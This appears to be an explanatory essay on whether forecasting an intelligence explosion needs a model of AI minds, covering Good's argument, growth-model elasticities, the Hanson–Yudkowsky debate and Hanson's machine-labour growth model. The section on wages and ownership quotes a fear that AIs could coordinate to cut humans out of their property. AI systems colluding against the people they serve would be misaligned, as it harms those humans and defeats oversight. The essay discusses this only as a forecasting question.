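# Does predicting an intelligence explosion require looking inside AI minds?

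## The intelligence explosion argument and the dispute over black boxes

An intelligence explosion is an accelerating rise in AI ability that feeds on itself as AI systems improve AI. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea and gave the standard argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. Its successor could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought that this would follow "unquestionably". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

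Sixty years later, the argument is still central to discussions of AI safety. The economist Noah Smith (2026) wrote in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that almost every conversation about AI safety he hears in San Francisco or reads on technology blogs centres on such an event.

Good's argument gives a reason to think that the machine could build something better, but it leaves open how much better, so his premises are consistent with both runaway growth and a plateau. If each machine designs a successor 10% more able than itself, ability rises more than a hundredfold after fifty generations. But if the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, ability levels off about 21% above the first machine.

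Good came closest to putting a number on it when he answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good granted that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that whoever could build one could get ultraintelligence "at double the cost". He gave no calculation for this guess, and it covers the cost of only one step, while an explosion depends on the steps after it.

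In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) called the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further cognitive work an AI gains by using cognitive work to make minds larger, faster or better designed. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If k is below one, the reaction dies away, which Yudkowsky compares to an AI "fizzle". If k is slightly above one, the reaction grows steadily, much as the world economy has. If k is far above one, the reaction explodes.

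Fermi's pile had a neutron multiplication factor (k) of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this because he understood uranium atoms; someone who had only the graph of past neutron levels would have had no warning that growth could be so fast. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent, and he admits that nobody understands the range of possible cognitive algorithms as Fermi understood neutrons. The example still shows that past growth may not reveal how easily a process could speed up.

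According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), current evaluations increasingly measure parts of the feedback loop, but they do not yet show how a gain in an AI's research ability affects the productivity of later AI development.

### How growth models represent the loop

Most forecasts of an intelligence explosion now use economists' tools to describe such a loop. The basic tool is the production function, a formula that relates quantities of inputs to a quantity of output. For example, a laboratory's yearly number of ideas might equal the square root of the product of its number of researchers and its number of computers. With 100 computers, 100 researchers would then produce 100 ideas a year, and 400 researchers would produce 200.

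An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. In this laboratory, the elasticity of ideas with respect to researchers is 0.5, so increasing the number of researchers by 1% increases the number of ideas by 0.5%.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies both tools to AI. In its models, the outcome depends on the elasticity of the rate of new improvement with respect to the level of technology already achieved, with outside inputs such as human labour held fixed. The table shows how many years each fourfold rise takes for an index of AI technology that starts at 100 and initially rises by 10 points a year.

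| Elasticity | From 100 to 400 | From 400 to 1,600 | From 1,600 to 6,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 1 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the index keeps rising but its growth rate falls. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the index grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. After a century it is about 22,000 times its starting value, and it remains finite at every later date. In the bottom row, the intervals of ten years, five, two and a half and so on add up to twenty, so the index passes every finite level before year twenty and reaches infinity in finite time.

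The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a version of this for AI in 1985, and Toby Ord (2026) retells it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If AI does the research that makes computers faster, and runs on those computers, each doubling of speed halves the wait for the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third half a year, and the formula gives infinite speed at the end of year four. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do that. The claim is that such a curve might fit a large part of the rise before some limit takes over. He also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date, so the two ideas in the table are not the only possibilities.

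Authors disagree about which part of this range counts as an "explosion". Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time, and call the milder condition, an elasticity above one, "self-sustaining acceleration". The broader meaning, any rise that feeds itself and accelerates, covers both.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity has been well below one, which is why steady progress there has needed more and more researchers. AI adds a second feedback route, because better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of this route is the product of its two elasticities. If 1% better algorithms make AI 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.5%, the route contributes 0.4. If the direct effect of existing technology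 on new improvement is 0.3, the total is 0.7 and progress slows down. If the 0.5 were 1 instead, the total would be 1.1, which is enough for progress to accelerate.

That 0.5 summarizes much of what there is to know about the AI as a researcher. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it may fall if AI can help with only some parts of research, or if computing power for experiments runs short, and that Good's explosion may then fail to follow. A forecaster can try to estimate the number from outside, by watching what AI adds to research, or can ask which features of the AI produce the number and might change it. Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about roughly this choice.

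### The debate of 2008

Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued at length in blog posts about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, which they called "foom". James Miller and Carl Shulman wrote guest posts, and Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question again in person in 2011. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange.

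Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use a set of tools to improve those same tools in private until it can burst out and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team introduced the computer mouse in 1968 and built early hypertext as part of a deliberate plan to make tools that help make tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that, besides a few big insights, good tools need thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds would be exempt from this need.

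By December he had narrowed the dispute to the power of "architecture" compared with the content an AI accumulates. "Architecture" meant the most important and least modular features of an AI's design. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million. Hanson thought even that was "nowhere near enough" for one project to grow from obscurity to world dominance. In the AI research he had looked at, he saw a few recycled architectures and no dense run of powerful insights.

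Yudkowsky replied on 8 December 2008 with a post titled "True Sources of Disagreement". He was bothered that Hanson's analyses contained "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans". On his reading, these boxes become more numerous and cheaper to build, teach and run, but not faster, let alone smarter. He thought Hanson treated AIs like emulations, or ems, which are hypothetical software copies of particular human brains, whereas "in my world, you look inside the black box".

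His reasons were partly physical. Human neurons run at less than a millionth the speed of transistors, so he thought it should be possible to run a brain a million times faster, and he saw no reason to think evolution had brought the brain's software closer to its limits than it had brought the hardware. He also held that adding minds, speeding them up, enlarging them and redesigning them follow different scaling laws. For example, ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred researchers can do in a hundred years, although the person-years are equal. A model that varies only the number and price of minds would therefore leave out what he expected to be the dominant factor in the future.

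The physical comparison is good evidence that the human brain can be improved upon, but much weaker evidence about how hard those improvements would be to achieve, and so about the returns that Good left open. Hanson complained more generally that Yudkowsky relied on "unvetted abstractions", concepts that nobody had tested against experience. Yudkowsky called this a strong point, but replied that the mathematics of his own small model owed at least as much to experience as Hanson's did.

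The model starts from Moore's law, the steady exponential growth of computing power. With biological researchers, the speed of computers grows as e<sup>t</sup>, where t is calendar time. Put emulated researchers on those computers, and the time that counts for progress is the time they live through, y, which passes as fast as the computers run:

dy/dt = e<sup>y</sup>, and therefore y = −ln(C − t).

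The constant C depends on the starting point, and as the date approaches C, the researchers' own time goes to infinity, as in Solomonoff's example. Yudkowsky limited the claim to the period in which Moore's law would have stayed exponential anyway. Hanson replied, among other things, that he had explicitly discussed faster ems and that any model of minds suitable for forecasting world trends must leave out detail.

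Researchers who study neural networks use "black box" in a different sense, for a network when they cannot work out how it arrives at its outputs. Yudkowsky was complaining about forecasting models that represent an AI system only by its output, number or cost. A forecaster might understand every connection in a network and still enter it in a growth model as one more worker. A forecaster with no idea what the network computes could still work out the effects of running it ten times faster.

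### Three degrees of looking inside

That last case shows that the phrase "look inside" is imprecise. It can mean giving the minds in a model attributes such as speed and size, splitting their work into tasks, or studying the algorithms and training that produce them. Later models differ in how much of this detail they include, and some of the best known include none.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether software progress alone could keep accelerating once AI can do all AI research, if the stock of chips stays fixed. They put the number of automated researchers into a simple growth model. In such models, the labour supply is often computing power multiplied by the AI's efficiency, so an AI that needs a hundredth of the computing power counts as a hundred times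 as many workers of the same quality. Ord says this describes an "efficiency explosion", or more exactly a "labour explosion", and that nobody has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on becoming smarter. Anders Sandberg found the same gap in a 2010 survey of growth models. Yudkowsky quotes him as saying that filling it seemed to require an understanding of superhuman minds in general, or at least some way to bound their capacities and growth rates.

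The smallest step beyond counting minds is to give them attributes, such as speed or size. Although Yudkowsky's complaint was about brain design, his own toy model goes only this far. Its researchers are people in every respect except that they run faster. Such a model requires no theory of thought, only a number for speed or size and an assumption about how that number affects progress.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Karthik Tadepalli, 2026) represents AI research as a continuous range of tasks, some of which AI can perform and some of which only people can. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the work it delivers per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do. Suppose AI can do 80 tasks out of 100. Doubling its efficiency doubles what a given stock of chips can deliver on those 80 but leaves the other 20 to the human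 staff. A model that only counts workers would record this as twice as many workers. Separating capability from efficiency lets Tadepalli ask whether gains in one can make up for a lack of gains in the other. The model takes as given which tasks AI can do and does not explain why it can do them.

To explain that, a forecaster has to study algorithms and training. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast conversation between James Tillman and Davidson, gives the example of breakthroughs that show their benefits only at large scale. These include the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and mixture of experts, which uses only part of a network for each piece of input. If such breakthroughs are typical, automated researchers with small budgets for experiments have a problem, because a valuable idea may look worthless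 in a small test. Adding researchers does not solve this problem, and a forecaster who only counted researchers would miss it.

Good spent most of his 1965 paper at this level. He believed that designing an ultraintelligent machine requires a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, and he developed a theory of how groups of neurons might store memory and meaning. His paragraph on the explosion doesn't use that theory. He expected the theory to explain part of the behaviour of the first ultraintelligent machine, which he thought would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He wrote of the later ones, which machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

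## AI as additional workers in Hanson's growth model

Long before Hanson debated Yudkowsky, his *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998) took a textbook model of economic growth and added computers that can do a person's job. Hanson needed only the computers' price and the assumption that their labour counts the same as human labour, not an account of how they think. With settings he considered conservative, the world economy in the model then doubles every 18 months.

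### From helping workers to replacing them

The model has three inputs. L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is every other form of capital, from factories to people's education. A stands for the general level of technology, and yearly output is

Y = A L<sup>α</sup> K<sup>β</sup> M<sup>γ</sup>.

The exponents are elasticities. Hanson next splits labour into two parts, L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to substitute for people. The model's only assumption about machine intelligence is that the two kinds of labour can be added together. Ten machine workers add exactly what ten people add, and a machine twice as productive as a person counts as two people.

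Unlike intelligent machines, which replace workers, ordinary computers complement them. They multiply labour in the formula, so adding more of them raises output and, since the competitive wage is αY/L, wages too.

The price of machine workers determines when the replacement starts. Hanson assumes that ordinary computers and machine workers have the same price, that this price falls steadily, and that investors put their money wherever it earns most. A machine that loses value quickly has to earn a lot to be worth buying. If interest is 10% a year and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous decline of about 35% a year, a new machine must earn about 45% of its price per year. If a human worker earns $40,000 a year, nobody buys machine workers until their price drops to about $90,000. Until then, wages rise in step with output per person, which fits the historical record.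 Afterwards, whenever the wage is above what a machine has to earn, investors buy more machines, which pushes the wage down. Two years later, a machine costs $45,000 and the wage is $20,000.

Hanson gave a plainer version ten years later in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). He pictured tasks as a landscape, with those that people do best on high ground and those that machines do best under the sea. As machines get cheaper or smarter, the water rises. Each time machines take over a task, someone loses a job, but the tasks that people still do best become more valuable. When machines took over much of car assembly in the 1920s, wages rose for machinists and car designers and fell for saddle makers and stable hands. So far the gains have mostly outweighed the losses, but Hanson saw no reason why this must continue.

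The 1998 paper also has a version of this, in which jobs are ranked from the smallest human advantage over computers to the largest. Suppose the advantage is three times as large at the 75th-percentile job as at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by an average of 22% a year, computers go from doing a quarter of the jobs to three-quarters in four years. Output per person more than doubles in that time, but people are left with a third of the jobs they had, and the wage falls by about a quarter.

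### Why output then doubles in months

A workshop example shows why it matters that an owner can buy workers. Suppose the workshop's yearly output is the square root of the product of its number of workers and its number of machines. It starts with 100 of each, so it makes 100 units a year. A machine costs one unit, and the owner continuously spends 40% of output on expansion. If only machines are for sale, each new machine leaves fewer workers per machine, and yearly output rises by 20 units each year, reaching 300 after ten years and 500 after twenty.

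Now suppose the owner can also buy workers, at one unit each, and splits the money evenly between workers and machines. The new workers are no cleverer or faster than the original hundred. Output again rises by 20 units a year at first, but the workshop no longer runs short of workers, so output keeps growing at the same percentage rate. It reaches about 740 units after ten years and about 5,500 after twenty.

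Hanson's assumptions are more cautious than those in the workshop example, where doubling every input doubles output. In his main example, the exponents are 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for general capital and 0.02 for ordinary computers. They add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. He also assumed that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years.

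These trends raise output directly, and reinvestment multiplies the effect. When output rises by 1%, investors build 1% more capital, which raises output again and leads them to build still more. Before machine workers arrive, the exponents on the things investors can build add up to 0.52. An initial rise of 1% therefore leads to further rises of 0.52%, 0.27% and so on, for a total of 2.08%. Once investors can also build labour, the exponents add up to 0.77 and the total is 4.35%. The table combines these multipliers with each trend's direct effect, in percentage points a year.

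| | Before machine workers | With machine workers |
|---|---|---|
| General technology | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human population | 0.38 | 0 |
| Falling computer prices | 0.69 | 9.36 |
| Total push | 2.07 | 10.36 |
| Multiplier from reinvestment | 2.08 | 4.35 |
| Growth of output | 4.3% | 45% |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months |

The largest change is in the third row. Computer prices fall equally fast in both columns, but in the second column they also set the cost of labour. If they stopped falling, the second column would come to 1.00 times 4.35, which is about the old growth rate. So with Hanson's own numbers, buying workers speeds up growth only if the workers keep getting cheaper, and his forecast depends heavily on the future price of computing.

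The doubling time is also sensitive to the exponents. When Hanson raised all three by a fifth, and slowed general technological progress to keep growth before machine workers about the same, the multiplier rose to about 13 and the new doubling time fell to under six months. He also considered jobs that only people can fill, perhaps because customers like the status of being served by a real human. If such jobs keep a fifth of labour's original exponent, output takes 27 months to double instead of 18.

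In all these versions, technology improves at a fixed rate no matter how many machine workers there are. Growth jumps from one steady rate to another and stays there, so the result is not an intelligence explosion. Hanson called it an "intelligence population explosion".

Hanson did try a feedback loop, in which general technology improves as total production accumulates and computers get cheaper as people make more of them. Cutting the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 and giving the difference to machines shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Cutting it to 0.24 leaves no steady growth rate, and growth accelerates without end. A model this sensitive to a change of 0.001 in an exponent is a poor guide to actual growth rates, and Hanson did not base his argument on it. In the mailing-list post *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998), he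 explained that models of this kind allow more variation in growth rates and that economists agree less about how to build them.

By 2008 Hanson gave more weight to feedback, meaning that computers improve faster when more people use and study them. His IEEE Spectrum article gives this as the third reason for faster growth, after two others: a factory can turn out workers much faster than families and schools can, and the cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows. Hanson added that it is enough for machines to do most important mental tasks as well as people do, and that the forecast does not depend on how quickly they become more intelligent.

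### Wages and ownership

In the main example, the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months while output doubles every eighteen. Output per worker therefore halves every two years, and so does the wage. Hanson compared this with the theory of Thomas Malthus, in which population grows until it uses up any gain in income. Wages could fall below what a human needs to live on if machines can subsist on less.

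That does not have to make people poor. When a reader of the 1998 paper took it to imply poverty for all, Hanson replied that his results fit two extremes equally well, one in which humans receive all of the economy's consumption and one in which they receive only as much per head as the machines. The outcome depends on who owns the capital, including the machines themselves. If people keep a constant fraction of it, their income grows with the economy, by 45% a year in the main example. The same growth would ruin someone who had only their labour to sell.

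The equations don't show whether people would keep their property. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, compared the humans of such a world to today's retirees. Workers could kill retirees and take their savings, but they don't, partly because that would threaten institutions everyone relies on. Yudkowsky was much less confident. In a 2008 comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he feared that AIs "would have no trouble coordinating to cut the legacy humans out". The growth model assumes Hanson is right, since the machines in it earn wages and repay their owners or lenders however many machines there are.

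### Emulations as ready-made workers

Hanson thought machine workers would most likely come from brain emulation. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he argued that engineers might copy a human brain before anyone could write an equally intelligent program. They would take a brain apart, record its small units (such as synapses or cells) and how those units connect, and run a computer model of each unit. If the models were good enough, the whole should respond as the original brain did. Hanson compared this to porting software to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it uses.

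An employer would not need to understand the copy either, since it could do the job the original did. This is a good reason to treat emulations as opaque, and it also supports adding them to human workers, as in L = H + U. Most machines are much better at some tasks than at others, so they take over human jobs piecemeal. Emulations would have roughly human strengths and weaknesses, and Hanson expected that once they became cheap, they could take on a vast range of jobs at about the same time.

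Hanson illustrates how a labour market for uploads might work with a contract lawyer who has become an upload. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy would earn enough to find its life worth living, perhaps even after repaying a loan for its brain and body. The copy needs no childhood or law school. If even a few lawyers reason this way, they keep making copies until the wage for contract law is close to the lowest that any one of them will accept. A large share of contract lawyers would then be copies of the same person.

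Emulations also let a forecaster use what is already known about people. In his 2012 talk, Hanson sorted his predictions by how much they assume. Some, such as falling wages and a fast-growing population, apply to any worker that a factory can make. Others assume workers who remember being human and who gossip, argue and fall in love. For example, human managers spend much of their time in meetings with one another. Hanson suggested that in a firm of 341 employees, a single emulation running 21 times faster could replace the top 21 managers, which would remove the need for those meetings. He limited these predictions to an early era in which nobody can take emulated minds apart or merge them. An emulation is then "a big opaque black box" that an employer either uses or doesn't, he said.

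The evidence about people is weaker for emulations, because they would not be typical people. Hanson expected firms to pick perhaps a few hundred of the smartest, most conscientious and most adaptable humans and make enormous numbers of copies of them. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016) about *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book on such a society, objected that the whole analysis depends on who those people are and that no standard theory predicts who they would be. Caplan guessed that firms would copy the most robot-like people and treat them as slaves, in which case at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong. This is a serious problem for predictions about how emulations would live. It matters much less for the growth rate, which depends on what the copies can do and what they cost, and would be about the same whether they were volunteers or slaves.

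Another objection is that people would start changing how the emulations work inside. Hanson expected firms to make emulations several orders of magnitude more efficient by trying many shortcuts and checking that the copy stayed sane. In another comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky answered that anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane could also upgrade it. He thought that without such upgrades the scenario was "just more of the same but faster".

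Hanson explained that he was measuring the savings against a first emulation that would probably contain far more detail than it needed. That is a fair answer for the early savings, since an engineer can remove useless detail by trial and error. But he also expected a richer emulation economy to explore how to enlarge and reorganise minds, though he thought progress would be very hard. So by his own account, treating minds as opaque fits only a particular period, and he did not estimate how long it would last.

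### The argument about omitted factors

Hanson answered Yudkowsky's 2008 complaint about black boxes a day later in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* He found the complaint odd because critics usually accuse economists of the opposite, since economic models are full of people who live forever, know everything, care only about themselves and never make mistakes. Physicists make similar simplifications when they assume frictionless surfaces. Hanson wrote that any model people can solve leaves out almost everything, and that what matters is which omissions "would most mislead us". To a first approximation, economists usually can't tell whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs.

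Hanson listed some ways to make the agents more like AIs. They could copy themselves, save backups and run at different speeds. Unlike emulations, they might also trade parts of minds or show others their inner workings to prove their honesty. Yudkowsky commented that this still left out AIs enlarging their brains and redesigning themselves. Hanson answered that the trade in mind parts already covered both. Economists assume that every product can improve, and he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how easily mind parts improve and how much a better part adds.

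Hanson's 1998 model can represent some improvements to AI minds as a fall in the price of machine workers. One example is a redesign that lets a mind do the same job with half the computing power. If such redesigns made the price halve every year instead of every two years, Hanson's formula would give growth of 86% a year and a doubling time of about ten months.

The two returned to the subject in 2013, when Yudkowsky wrote that a forecast based only on an increase in the number of emulations seemed to imply that the returns from larger, faster and better-designed minds were negligible. Hanson had read a draft, and Yudkowsky printed his reply in a footnote. Hanson wrote that building "a formal model that excluded these factors" did not mean he thought their effects negligible, and that it is usually impossible to build a model that neglects nothing important. Yudkowsky agreed that this was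 "surely true", but said that the omissions in this case resulted in "a predictable directional bias".

Hanson's defence is correct about models in general, but it does not address this point. Leaving something out does little harm if it could push the result either way, or if its effect is small. Leaving out better minds, however, makes the forecast too low. Someone with money to spend on computing power can always buy more copies of the same mind, and will choose a larger or better-designed one only if it gives more for the money, so having that option can raise the return on the investment but can't lower it. A forecaster can therefore know the direction of the error without knowing how minds work.

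Hanson called his estimates conservative, and the 1998 paper lists several other reasons why they are probably too low, including the model's assumption that technology does not improve faster when the economy grows faster. This bias doesn't matter if the estimates are meant as a minimum, but it does if they are meant as a best guess. Yudkowsky was objecting to the second use, treating the model as a good estimate of an intelligence explosion's total impact.

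Even the minimum depends on the assumption about computer prices. If prices halved every four years instead of every two, the formula would give growth of about 25% a year and a doubling time of nearly three years. The minimum would then be too high, whereas Yudkowsky argued that it was too low, and the model doesn't show which error would be larger. Yudkowsky conceded that he lacked the data for quantitative predictions like Hanson's and could say only that the missing factors all pointed "way up".

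Hanson's model also cannot represent a mind that no number of people could match, whatever price it assigns to machines. In L = H + U, labour adds up, so enough ordinary people can always match any machine. Yudkowsky thought a sensible model of minds should not imply that ten chimpanzees could replace a human, and people might be equally unable to replace some machines. The most detailed version of the 1998 model has the same limitation. It gives people an advantage over computers at every job because humans are "smarter", and computers get jobs only because they are cheap. As Yudkowsky noted, Hanson did not try to model an agent smarter than any existing human, or ask whether such an agent could invent a smarter one.

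Such an agent's discoveries could enter the model only through the rates at which general technology improves and computers get cheaper. If they made general technology improve by 5% a year instead of 1%, for example, output would grow by about 62% a year instead of 45%. But the 5% would have to come from outside the model, such as from a theory of what smarter minds can discover or from evidence about minds that are already improving.

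## When past trends stop applying to new kinds of mind

When Hanson and Yudkowsky met in Oxford before their 2008 debate, Hanson suggested testing Yudkowsky's theory against past growth rates. It had never occurred to Yudkowsky that his ideas about minds should yield numbers (*The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky 2008). Hanson thought past growth was one of the few solid guides for predicting growth with machine intelligence. Yudkowsky thought human brains had produced all of that growth, so nobody should extend the trend past the point where other kinds of mind take over the work.

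### Forecasting from similar cases

An outside view is a forecast from the record of similar past cases, without modelling the details of the present one. An inside view starts from those details, such as the plan and the obstacles to it. Outside views have done better in experiments on everyday tasks, and Yudkowsky (2010) describes some of these experiments in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. In one, people asked exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected, on average, to finish more than a week before Christmas. People asked only for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In a similar experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. An outside view would have been right, because the students said they had finished similar work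 one day before the deadline in the past.

Hanson (2008), in *Outside View of Singularity*, applied this lesson to economic history, using "singularity" to mean an abrupt jump to much faster growth. He complained that nearly everyone who wrote about the next singularity imagined in detail how it might happen, and that errors accumulate quickly in such reasoning. He looked at earlier jumps instead, drawing on his paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998). That paper fits curves to estimates of world output over two million years, most of them based on population estimates. In the fit Hanson preferred, history consists of a few "growth modes", long periods in which the economy doubles at regular intervals. He added the growth of the largest animal brains as an earlier mode.

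| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million years ago | unknown |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million years ago | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

The world economy doubles about every 15 years. In this fit, that is because the change from farming to industry is slow and was only half complete around 2020.

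Hanson then assumed that the next speed-up would be about as large as one of these three. Dividing 6.3 years by each of them gives an economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He also used past eras to estimate the date. World output doubled about nine times under hunting, between seven and eight times under farming, and more than nine times so far under industry, so the next speed-up looks due. If industry lasts for sixteen doublings, as brain growth did, the speed-up would come around 2072.

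These figures are uncertain because they depend largely on whether the industrial revolution counts as one jump or two. Hanson also fitted the data with a simple sum of four exponentials, and the average error was almost the same, 1.8% instead of 1.7%. But this fit splits the industrial revolution into two smaller steps, with speed-ups of only about 15 and 4 times. If the next speed-up resembles one of those, the economy will double every one to four years rather than in weeks.

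Hanson's published estimates varied accordingly. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a mailing-list announcement, gave a doubling time between one month and four years. The abstract of a later version of the growth-modes paper "weakly suggests" a doubling time in days. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson gave a week to a month, based on past speed-ups of 60 to 250 times. Applied to today's 15-year doubling time, however, those speed-ups give three weeks to three months. A range of a week to a month fits a starting doubling time of about six years.

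Hanson checked his curves against history by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-curve fit predicts that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the fit he preferred predicts 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. Industrial growth was well under way by 1900, though, so this check can't show whether the method would anticipate a new growth mode.

A harder test is to imagine a forecaster in 1700 who has only the first three rows of the table. Dividing the latest doubling time, 909 years, by each of the two earlier speed-ups predicts that the next will be about four to six years. World output went on to double every 15 years, which is slower than predicted but much closer to the prediction than to 909. This counts in favour of Hanson's method, although it is a single case. When Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the pattern failed, Hanson put the chance of that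 at between a quarter and a half.

### "Test Near, Apply Far"

Hanson trusted such crude records because he thought new theories should prove useful on familiar cases before anyone relies on them for unfamiliar ones. He explained this rule in a December 2008 post, *Test Near, Apply Far*, arguing that new theories are easy to generate. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast topics in the distant future. He said they could, but that anyone who doubted the markets should test them on questions where many similar forecasts come due quickly. Likewise, he thought an astronomer who explains the great voids in the universe by a new kind of matter should first look for that matter nearby.

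Growth economics does well by this standard. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post *Whence Your Abstractions*, Hanson pointed out that thousands of researchers had spent decades trying out the field's concepts on other systems. Yudkowsky, by contrast, relied on concepts he had largely worked out for himself.

Hanson also denied that he was drawing superficial analogies. He argued that whether two things are similar depends on the question. A hammer's length and the weight of its head, for example, matter for how hard it hits, but someone choosing a wall decoration would look at its colour and texture, and might find it similar to a mask. He thought that farming, industry and machine intelligence were similar in the respects that matter for growth.

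Yudkowsky replied that there are two ways to predict that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. One is to note that other people who drank it died. The other is to know that a chemical in hemlock stops nerves from controlling muscles, which would be enough to make the prediction even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. He then asked how Hanson would have predicted the effects of human intelligence using only ideas that observers could have tested before humans existed. Hanson answered that such observers might not have had enough evidence to make decent predictions.

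That concession is important because it means his rule may not help predict the largest changes. But an untested theory would not necessarily have predicted them better. An observer of the first humans could have invented many theories about what they would do, and most would have been wrong.

### The Lucas critique

Economists also have reason to distrust trends. While the US Federal Reserve was trying to keep inflation moderate, unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, a relationship called the Phillips curve. When the Federal Reserve tried to use this relationship to create jobs by letting prices rise faster, employers and workers began to expect the inflation, and the curve shifted. By the mid-1970s the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment.

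For example, suppose workers and firms expect 2% inflation and agree on a 2% pay rise. If prices then rise by 5%, labour becomes about 3% cheaper relative to what firms sell, so firms hire more people. The next year, workers expect 5% inflation and ask for a 5% rise. Labour is no longer relatively cheap, so the extra jobs disappear, but inflation stays at 5%.

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas drew a general lesson from this, now called the Lucas critique. An observed regularity may fail once the behaviour that produced it changes, so a forecast needs to be based on deeper causes. For inflation, these might include what people want and what technology allows them to make, which a change in central bank policy would not alter.

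Yudkowsky thought that trends in technology have the same weakness, because all of them came from people whose brains stayed about the same size and speed. A trend may hold for centuries and still fail when that condition changes. He did not object to extending a trend while its causes stayed in place. In 2008, for example, he said he would not bet against someone who extended Moore's law to 2015, since human engineers would still be designing the chips.

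### Moore's law when the researchers run on the chips

Yudkowsky's main example came from a conversation in about 2001 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had a graph on which Moore's law continued at its usual pace even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked whether that made sense. Kurzweil replied that superhuman machines were exactly what would keep the trend going. (Yudkowsky adds that this was an answer on the spot, and that Kurzweil may have changed his mind since.)

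Yudkowsky thought this got the causes backwards. Chips improve because engineers work on them, so faster engineers should improve them faster. Suppose computing speed doubles every 18 months when researchers think at a constant speed, and the researchers now run on the computers they design. As in Solomonoff's example, each doubling then takes half as long as the one before (18 months, then 9, then 4.5 and so on), so speed becomes infinite after 36 months.

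Yudkowsky's small model from the 2008 debate, in which y is the researchers' own time and t is calendar time, does the same without steps:

dy/dt = e<sup>y</sup>.

Rearranging this gives e<sup>−y</sup> dy = dt, and integrating both sides gives e<sup>−y</sup> = C − t, so y = −ln(C − t) and the researchers' speed is 1/(C − t). With an 18-month doubling time, their speed becomes infinite after about 26 months instead of 36, because they benefit from each small improvement immediately rather than waiting for a full doubling.

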